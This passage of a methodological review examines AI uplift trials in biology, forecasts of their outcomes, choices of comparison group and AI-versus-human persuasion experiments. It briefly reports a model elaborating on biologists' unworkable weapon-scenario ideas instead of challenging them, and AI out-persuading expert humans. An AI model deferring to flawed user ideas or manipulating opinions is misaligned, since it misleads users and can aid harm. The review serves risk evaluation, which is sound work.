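Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, they simplified the cloning task and never asked anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project, so success at all three core tasks does not prove that someone could carry out the whole process alone. These simplifications probably raised success rates in both arms, but their effect on the difference between the two is unclear.

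### Los Alamos and the argument over significance tests

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that uplift studies should not rely on significance tests at all. They ran a pilot study with 10 employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, and five had only the internet. Everyone had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and anyone who failed could try again.

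On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, four people with AI and three without it had finished, which narrowed the gap from 40 percentage points to 20. Laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without it. Experts gave hints to participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without expert help.

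A study this small can rarely produce a significant result. The test that Hong and colleagues used would give a P value of 0.26 for three successes in the AI arm against one in the control arm. With one success in the control arm, only five out of five in the AI arm would have met the 0.05 threshold. Romero-Severson and colleagues correctly describe their results as consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no effect.

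They object to significance tests for reasons beyond the size of the pilot. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for a formal test to make sense, and that success in a laboratory is too hard to measure. They also argue that regulators do not currently face a decision that depends on a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather have researchers break a task into stages, record the mistakes people make at each one and watch how they use the AI. In the pilot's early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. This observation, which a comparison of success rates would have missed, led the team to suggest that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to explain how to operate specific laboratory equipment.

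Differences between people are a poor reason to abandon significance testing, though, because a test measures how often chance would produce a gap of three successes to one if AI had no effect. Without a test, readers of the Los Alamos results can only judge by impression whether AI helped.

Describing performance in detail also gives researchers more results to choose from. Hong and colleagues could have reported that AI users did worse on the core sequence, that they succeeded at cell culture six days sooner, or that they led at 21 of 22 steps. All three are true, but they suggest different conclusions. The team pre-registered one main outcome, so readers know which result it would have treated as decisive, whichever way it came out.

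Romero-Severson and colleagues have a better case against reporting only that a result was "not significant". In Hong's trial, the result was compatible with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. Reporting the estimate with its margin of error solves this problem, and researchers can still use the test. A yes-or-no decision may also come to depend on such trials. The trial author writing for METR wants AI companies to think in advance about which trial results would oblige them to introduce safeguards. A company that does so will need a rule for deciding whether a trial has produced such a result.

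The two studies also show why it is difficult to choose a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since AI can improve results only slightly on an easy task. The core sequence in Hong's trial came close to meeting that standard, so the researchers had only nine successes to analyse. Such a task can reveal a large improvement but rarely a small one. Both teams recommend measuring progress at each stage, which is a way to learn more from fewer people.

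### What experts expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the answers of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table shows the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks, and the gain and risk ratio that each pair of medians implies.

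| | Without AI | With AI | Gain (percentage points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

A forecast of the control arm's success rate is a modelled baseline, so the trial directly tests whether expert judgement can replace a control group. Suppose Active Site had given everyone AI, observed a success rate of 5.2%, and asked experts how many would have succeeded without it. Its estimate of AI's effect would have depended on whom it asked: a drop of about 3 percentage points based on the superforecasters' 8%, about 7 based on the overall median of 12%, and about 25 based on the virologists' 30%. The measured difference was 1.4 points.

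The observed rates are also uncertain. The control arm's rate of 6.6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%, which includes the overall forecast of 12% but not the virologists' 30%. The AI arm's interval is about 2% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high. The typical forecaster was therefore more clearly wrong about what novices could do with AI than without it.

The virologists were furthest off on both rates, but their medians imply a relative benefit of 1.33, which is smaller than the superforecasters' and almost the same as the 1.32 from Hong's pooled model. This may be luck, but it shows that someone can badly misjudge how hard a task is and still make a sensible guess about how much AI helps, because the errors in the two rates partly cancel when one rate is divided by the other. This doesn't happen when a forecast for one arm is compared with a measurement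 of the other.

With 17 virologists and one trial, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so these results don't prove that virologists are worse forecasters in general. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which supports the ranking but doesn't settle it. Hong and colleagues also cite earlier research that found forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments, so excessive optimism about an intervention is not limited to AI.

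Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. They estimated the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change may have been small because forecasters saw novices' laboratory skills as only one of many influences on the risk.

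### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

AI may have helped so little for one of two main reasons. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text, or the models may have given bad advice. The distinction matters because a newer model could correct the advice without improving anyone's practical skills.

Several of Hong's findings fit the first explanation. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows technique better than a written answer. Those in the AI arm also lost confidence in the models between weeks two and eight, while those in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants in the AI arm did use their chatbots, averaging 23 prompts a day.

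The heaviest AI users also did not do significantly better at cell culture than the lightest. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody randomly assigned people to use AI more or less. People who got stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from asking. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out the odds of success more than doubling with a typical increase in use.

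The molecular cloning task provides the best evidence that the AI gave bad advice. Participants had to choose materials and a method on paper before starting the practical work, a task where a text-based assistant should be useful. Hong and colleagues found that the AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

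Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this task more closely in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, read participants' conversations with the models alongside their laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. This suggests that most people had a workable plan but failed when carrying it out in the laboratory.

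Many of the 56 people had requested several materials, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked each person's last attempt in the notebooks and found that 27 had used an incorrect combination and another four had used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original 56.

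If the other 31 people had also started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 participants in the AI arm would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who recognised a good plan were likely more capable than those who didn't, and better advice would not have made the two groups equal. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as a possible upper figure and note that people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway.

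The analysis covers only the AI arm, so it can't show whether people using the internet alone made more or fewer planning mistakes. It does show that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Errors by the mid-2025 models explain part of the trial's small effect, at least for cloning.

### Would newer models change the result?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that these models handle badly written prompts better. They conclude that a trial with such models could find more uplift. This predicts people's performance from the quality of the models' answers, and that kind of prediction failed in the 2025 trial, which began after models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests. The new evidence is more specific, though, because it concerns mistakes that participants encountered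 during the task.

Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial as models improve. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change if the trial were repeated. Their median forecast for the AI arm's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the 2026 forecast is right, a trial of the same size would have about five successes in the AI arm, one more than in 2025, which would be too small an improvement to distinguish from chance.

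## Why do trials on written biology tasks report larger gains?

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that access to LLMs made novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial in the same month and found no significant benefit on their main outcome. Both teams used leading models from mid-2025, so model generation can't explain the different results.

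### What Zhang and colleagues measured

The study used eight sets of tasks. Some were multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, with a limit of 90 minutes each, and the longest was a virology design exercise of up to 13 hours. Participants in the AI arm could consult several models and compare their answers. Those in the control arm could use the internet, with AI summaries in search results turned off.

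The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues treat it as a risk ratio when they write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The adjusted accuracy rates were about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which gives a risk ratio of about 3.4 and a gain of 12 percentage points. The exaggeration is modest because correct answers were rare.

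Most of the answers came from the ten people without science backgrounds, who alternated between the two conditions. Together they covered 206 questions in six of the eight task sets, with one or two people answering each question. They gave about 390 answers in total, or 39 per person. The 47 randomly assigned people with technical backgrounds mostly did one long task each.

Hundreds of answers from ten people contain less information than the same number from hundreds of people. Each of the ten worked in both conditions, which largely cancels out differences in their general ability but not differences in how much they gain from AI. Suppose those gains vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten people, the margin of error on the average gain is then at least 7 points, however many questions each person answers. With 100 people, it would be 2 points. If the published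 interval doesn't allow for this variation, it is too narrow to describe novices in general. Some participants had also tested language models or written prompts before, so they may have gained more from AI than most novices would.

The randomised tasks gave mixed results. On one coding task, people with AI scored 78% on average and people without it 17%. AI also clearly helped on a second coding task, but everyone scored zero on a third. On the 13-hour design exercise, people with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help there because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed to search for it. That is plausible, but the instructions also accidentally left out a required part, and some models refused to help.

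### Experts, novices and unaided models

For four of the task sets, Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with AI outscored these experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments fail, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3%, 31.0% and 10.4%, in the same order. The experts scored higher on the molecular biology set, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with AI.

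The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on these tests. The extra time alone doesn't explain the novices' results, since novices without AI had it too and did far worse. But the comparison can't show how experts would have done with the same time, and it covers only questions that someone can answer on paper.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biological research, models alone scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices with AI. Hindustan Times reports that newer models alone score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

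A novice could in principle have matched a model's score by copying out its answer. But 83% of participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to the models more tended to do better. This is only a correlation, though deferring is a good strategy when the model usually knows more than the user. Part of the gap between participants and models also arises because researchers can pick out the best model after marking the answers, whereas a participant has to choose between models without knowing which is right.

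People with AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, compared with 21.1% for the best model working alone. This is weak evidence that people improved on the models' answers, because the study used only 18 of the exam's questions and a few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online.

### The trials that developers run

AI developers also run their own uplift trials and summarise them in system cards, the reports on capabilities and risks that accompany new models. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In its trials, Anthropic compares its Claude models with the internet, because it considers that the most accessible alternative. It removes the models' safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the models can do.

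| Model and task | People with AI / without | Average score with AI | Ratio to control | Critical failures with AI (out of 18) | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapon acquisition plan | 8–10 per group | 63% | 2.53 | – | Ratio up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology protocol | 10 / 11 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 | Ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 failures |
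| Claude Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 12 / 6 | Shown only in a chart | – | 4.3 | Fewer than 1.8 failures |

A critical failure is a mistake that would by itself make the whole protocol fail.

To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score in the AI group would have produced a ratio of 4, below the threshold of 5.

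The observed ratio of 2.53 was in the range that Anthropic considered acceptable, but too close to the limit for the company to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. That caution was justified, because a trial of this size couldn't show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. The card gives both scores a margin of 13 percentage points but doesn't define it. If the margin is the standard deviation between participants, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7. If it is a standard error, the interval is much wider.

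The result for Claude Opus 4.5 was even closer to the threshold. Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus, and pre-registered a ratio above 2 as an important signal. The ratio was 1.97. If one of the ten people with AI had scored about 10 percentage points higher, the ratio would have reached 2.

The control group's performance also affected the result. Participants in this trial had four days, compared with two in the equivalent trial of Claude Opus 4, and the extra time raised the control group's average score from about 27% to 34%. Anthropic rightly compared each model with the control group from its own trial. Dividing Opus 4.5's score by the earlier control group's average would have given a ratio of 2.4, well above the threshold.

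By the time of the Mythos Preview trial in 2026, Anthropic had lowered the threshold from 4.5 critical failures, the limit it set for Opus 4.5, to fewer than 1.8 on average. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have counted as an important signal under the old limit. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the limit, and it could reasonably argue that a protocol with four critical failures is no more useful than one with five. But because the threshold changed between trials, readers can't rule out that the results influenced the change.

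None of the three cards explains how Anthropic assigned people to groups, so it is unclear whether the trials were randomised. The rubrics are not public either. The number of people in the Opus 4.5 trial appeared only in the later card for Mythos Preview, and that card's text doesn't state the control group's average score. *Section 2*, an online summary, reads it from the chart as 27%, while another summary gives 37%. If the AI group averaged 64%, as the second summary reports, it scored either 2.4 or 1.7 times as high as the control group. Anthropic says it withholds some sensitive thresholds and results from the public but shares its full assessment with outside testers.

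Anthropic also uses the term "uplift trial" for a study in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The study had no control group, and its estimate of uplift rested on outside experts' judgement of whether each plan would work and how much the model had contributed. The experts found no plan that was both heavily assisted and likely to succeed.

### The studies of 2024

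Earlier trials on written tasks found much smaller gains. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND asked people to plan a biological attack, some with an LLM and some without, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The participants with an LLM used publicly available models, which often refused to answer.

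OpenAI avoided most refusals in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by giving participants a research version of GPT-4. The study tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

These studies are now useful mainly as history, because the models they tested are far weaker than current ones. They still show that a written task doesn't guarantee a large gain. The model also has to be good enough to improve what people write.

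### Testing the explanations

Trials on written tasks probably report larger gains mainly because a model can complete a written task by itself. In the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic also ran the model five times without a participant. The resulting protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 for people using the model. The trial therefore largely measured how well Claude writes protocols, with people adding little. Hong's trial, by contrast, involved growing cells and assembling DNA, which no chatbot could have done.

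Hands-on skill accounts for at least part of the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 29 people in the AI arm of Hong's trial had a workable cloning plan, but only 12 of them completed the task. The other 17 failed at a stage that written tests don't cover, so all 29 could have received full marks on a written test.

Users may also fail to notice bad advice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the history of bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when it is wrong. Zhang's data support her. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident participants without AI. Expertise doesn't fully solve the problem, as Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated on biologists' unworkable ideas instead of challenging them.

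Bad advice lowers scores on written tasks too, so it explains the gap only if mistakes do more damage in the laboratory, which they probably do. A wrong answer on a test loses the marks for one question, but a wrong choice of material can ruin every later step of an experiment. People using Mythos Preview avoided about 76% of the 18 possible critical failures. If the failures were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.76^18, or less than 1%. Failures tend to cluster in weaker protocols, so the true chance could be higher, but nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol.

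Marking rules can turn a moderate improvement into a large ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, people must pick out every true statement from a list and get no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 55% of the time. If the judgements are independent, they get the whole question right 0.55⁵ ≈ 5% of the time. If AI raises the rate for each statement to 77%, the rate for the whole question rises to 27%. These are close to the scores that Zhang and colleagues observed. A 1.4-fold improvement per statement therefore produces a more than fivefold improvement per question.

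Low control scores make large ratios possible, but they don't explain why Zhang's trial found a benefit and Hong's didn't. Hong's control arm completed the core sequence 6.6% of the time, which is close to the 5% accuracy of Zhang's control participants, yet Hong's AI arm did slightly worse than its control arm.

Zhang's multiple-choice scores gave no partial credit, and when the researchers awarded it in a separate analysis, the AI arm still did better. The developers' rubrics did give partial credit, so a protocol could earn most of the marks and still be useless. Anthropic reports that every participant in the Claude Opus 4 trial made at least one critical mistake. If only workable plans had counted, both groups would have scored zero instead of differing by a ratio of 2.53.

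The gap between the arms might also have been smaller in the laboratory because participants had more time. Hong's control participants had eight weeks to find good videos and learn from their mistakes, while Zhang's had between 90 minutes and 13 hours for each task. Anthropic's control group scored better with four days than with two, which fits this explanation. But Zhang's control participants hardly improved as they spent longer on a task, so extra time may help only when people can practise or see the results of their work.

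### Should trials test novices or experts?

One reason to test novices is that they far outnumber experts, so a small gain among novices could add more risk than a large gain among experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause a biological catastrophe. A country with 100 million adults would contain 100 such people, but its 100,000 trained biologists would include an average of only 0.1. If AI raised the novices' chance of success by one percentage point, the expected number of successes would rise by 1, whereas a 50-point increase in the biologists' chance would raise it by only 0.05.

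The calculation fails if novices gain practically nothing, because zero gain multiplied by a large population is still zero. It also assumes that dangerous intentions are equally common in both groups and that experts act alone. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence scientist.

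People who favour testing experts also argue that experts will benefit first. Someone with laboratory skills may lack only one piece of knowledge, and a model might supply it long before it could guide a beginner through the whole process. A government that waits for novices to succeed would then be warned too late. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees may be more likely than novices to benefit.

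Experts may also have less to gain from AI, because many can do the work without it. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic said it helped most where the user knew least, although one cautioned that people may simply overlook errors outside their own field. According to the same card, experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, but PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise could not, even with the model. This suggests that specialist knowledge still mattered more than access to AI.

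The existing trials don't show whether AI helps experts more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a real difference. Joe Torres, from Hong's team, says researchers still lack good data on whether AI most helps experienced laboratory scientists or people unusually skilled at using AI. Experts are expensive to recruit and differ widely in ability, so it may help to have each one work both with and without AI, as Becker's programmers did.

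Who should take part in a trial depends on the decision it has to inform. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and a higher one for models that could help well-resourced teams to make new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A trial on novices could not have tested either claim, because both are about well-resourced teams.

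## How does the choice of comparison group change the measured gain?

Researchers who run a trial of AI must decide what the control arm may use. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described some studies that allowed only basic internet search and others that provided different software or access to human experts. The table lists the main options.

| Control condition | What the comparison measures |
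|---|---|
| No resources | How much AI helps someone who would otherwise rely on memory |
| Internet with AI blocked | What AI adds to ordinary searching and reading |
| Ordinary internet, including AI answers in search results | What a dedicated AI system adds to the web as it is now |
| An earlier or openly available model | What a new model adds to the AI that people can already get |
| Usual working tools | What would change if an employer gave its staff the AI today |
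| A human expert | Whether AI can match or replace the expert |

A trial can use human experts as the comparison in two ways. If people in the control arm can consult an expert, the trial compares AI help with expert help. If experts do the task themselves, the trial tests whether AI can replace them, which is different from measuring uplift.

The control condition also determines what counts as contamination. Reading an AI summary above the search results would break the rules of a trial like Hong's, which blocked AI, but it is part of the control condition in a trial that allows ordinary internet use.

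### One success rate, four ratios

Suppose 60% of people using a new AI model can diagnose a fault in an unfamiliar machine. Four research teams test the same model on similar people, each with a different control condition.

| Control condition | Success in control arm | Gain (percentage points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resources | 10% | 50 | 6.0 |
| Internet with AI blocked | 25% | 35 | 2.4 |
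| Ordinary internet | 40% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Earlier model | 50% | 10 | 1.2 |

All four ratios are correct, but an advertiser who claims the model makes people "six times as successful" would mislead anyone who already has a search engine, and a critic who says it improves success by only 20% would mislead anyone who has never used AI. It helps to publish the 60% success rate as well, because readers who know their own rate can work out how much they would gain.

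The choice of comparison group also affects safety thresholds like Anthropic's. With a warning level of 2, this model would trigger the warning in the first two trials but not in the others.

Weak control conditions also make trials cheaper because they need fewer participants. With a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, the sample-size formula given earlier requires about a dozen people per arm to detect a rise from 10% to 60%, but about 420 to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. A team with a small budget therefore has a reason to choose a comparison that few real users face.

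### Comparing chatbots with what people normally use

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group chose a search engine or a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's.

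Participants read descriptions of invented patients, ten in all. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers in advance.

Chatbot users were less likely than the control arm to name at least one relevant condition. The control arm's odds of doing so were 1.76 times theirs (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Chatbot users succeeded in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so the odds ratio implies that the control arm succeeded in at most about 48%. Chatbot users were therefore roughly 0.7 times as likely to succeed. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control arm.

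The control arm shows that the chatbot users, who were right 43% of the time, would have chosen about as well with their usual sources. They did about twice as well as someone guessing among five options, who would be right 20% of the time, but worse than the models alone, which were right 56.3% of the time on average. Neither of these comparisons shows whether the chatbots helped, because people with symptoms don't guess at random and don't have a doctor's written summary to paste into a chatbot.

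Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of conversations with real users. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user began by giving incomplete information. Users also often left correct suggestions out of their final answers.

Newer models may do better. The 2024 chatbots might have looked useful against a control group that had to rely on memory, but the trial had no such group.

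### Comparing AI with expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. The AI or a human tried to persuade 6,923 people in total. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a chatbot discussing a neutral topic, and did not tell them whether their partner was human.

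The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Its lead over humans was smaller and depended on who the human persuaders were.

| Human persuaders | Shift beyond the neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
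| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's measured advantage fell from 13 points to about 4 as the comparison group got stronger, although the AI performed about equally well throughout. Each of these leads was statistically significant.

The rules of the contest mattered as much as the opponents. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted comparison is more useful to a campaign choosing between AI and human staff, because speed is part of what it would be buying. The restricted one is a better test of whether AI makes better arguments, word for word. The humans also could not paste in prepared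 text or type while waiting for a reply, so they might do better in ordinary work.

These experiments mostly measured whether AI could replace human persuaders. The coaching came closest to measuring uplift. Forty-three debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise with the AI and see what it would have written in their earlier conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). There was no uncoached control group, so even a clear improvement could have come from practice.

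In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6p. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, based on dividing 21.3 by 6.6. This ratio compares the increases over the neutral chat, not the total donations. If the average donation after a neutral chat had been 40p, it would have been 46.6p after talking to a canvasser and 61.3p after talking to the AI, or about 1.3 times as much as with the canvasser.

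The threefold figure is also imprecise, because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. If the AI's lead over the canvassers stays at 14.7p, its effect is about 11 times theirs at the lower limit and about 2.3 times theirs at the upper limit.

A charity that replaced its canvassers with AI would expect to gain the 14.7p difference per conversation, before counting the savings on pay. If it used AI to reach people whom no canvasser would have contacted, it would expect to gain 21.3p. But when the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

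### The total effect of AI and the marginal effect of a new model

The total effect of AI is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what they would achieve with no AI at all. The marginal effect of a new model is the difference between what they achieve with it and with the AI already available. In the machine-fault example, success rises from 25% on an AI-free internet to 60% with the new model, a total effect of 35 percentage points. Success with the earlier model is 50%, so the marginal effect of the new one is 10 points. Risk ratios multiply instead of adding, so the total ratio is 2.0 for the earlier model times 1.2 for the new one, or 2.4.

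A company deciding whether to buy the new model needs to know its marginal effect over what staff use now, which may differ from person to person. Suppose 80% of staff already use the earlier model and 20% rely on memory. Their current success rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, so giving everyone the new model would add 18 percentage points. A trial on a representative sample of staff would measure this gain directly if the control arm kept its usual tools. The company could then compare the gain with the price.

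A public claim of benefit should be backed by a measure of the effect it describes. "AI has transformed fault-finding" is about the total effect, while "our latest model finds more faults" is about the marginal one. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe the people behind any human comparison, or to explain what they used instead. They note that some developers claim scores above the human average without saying how expert those humans were. The practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study want researchers to name the tool or way of working that AI displaces. They also suggest standard control conditions for common settings, to make trials easier to compare.

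A developer deciding whether to release a model has reason to look first at the marginal effect, because existing tools will usually remain available either way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses this reasoning in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which distinguishes heightened marginal risk from "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies it to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Releasing such a model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. The framework acknowledges that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, and that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm might follow.

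But "already available" can be temporary. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model because it runs on the company's servers, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. Releasing an open-weight model that only matches a closed one could therefore make a reversible risk permanent.

Comparing a model with a competitor's raises further problems. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to such comparisons as of October 2025. Some frameworks allowed a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that strict safeguards at one company achieve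 little in that situation. OpenAI added that it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and publicly acknowledge any change.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards, since much of the information is private. Even an accurate judgement might not be enough, because risk can grow with the number of users and people can combine models with different strengths. In the machine-fault example, the new model adds 10 points for someone who already uses the earlier one, but 50 for a new user who had relied on memory.

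### When the reference point moves

Control conditions go out of date. If a search engine starts showing AI answers, the control rate in the example rises from 25% to 40%, and the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.5 even though the tested model hasn't changed. A company that kept quoting 2.4 would overstate the gain for a new customer.

What a control group does can change even when its instructions stay the same. Bean and colleagues told the control group to use their normal sources, which in 2024 mostly meant search engines and health websites. They cite evidence that one in six American adults was already asking chatbots for health information at least once a month. As that habit spreads, a trial with the same instructions will increasingly compare one chatbot with another.

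Constantly updating the comparison creates the opposite problem. Suppose a developer approves any model that multiplies the success rate at a dangerous task by less than 1.5 compared with the previous model. If ten successive models each multiply it by 1.2, all ten pass, but a success rate that started at 10% has risen to 10% × 1.2¹⁰, or about 62%. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem.

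*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Its review found company policies inconsistent on this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the lack of a shared baseline as a problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in their baselines, each could justify reckless behaviour by predicting that the others will be reckless. It also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

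Another option is to fix the comparison at a particular date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk by how much a model helps novices compared with "tools available in 2021". For AI that speeds up AI research, it used OpenAI researchers' performance in 2024. A fixed date keeps the baseline from shifting over time, but a trial run today can't recreate the internet of 2021. Participants in a control arm with AI blocked can still find pages written since then, including pages written by AI. They may also have learned from chatbots or lost practice at working without them. Adjusting for those differences would require a modelled baseline, which can introduce its own errors.

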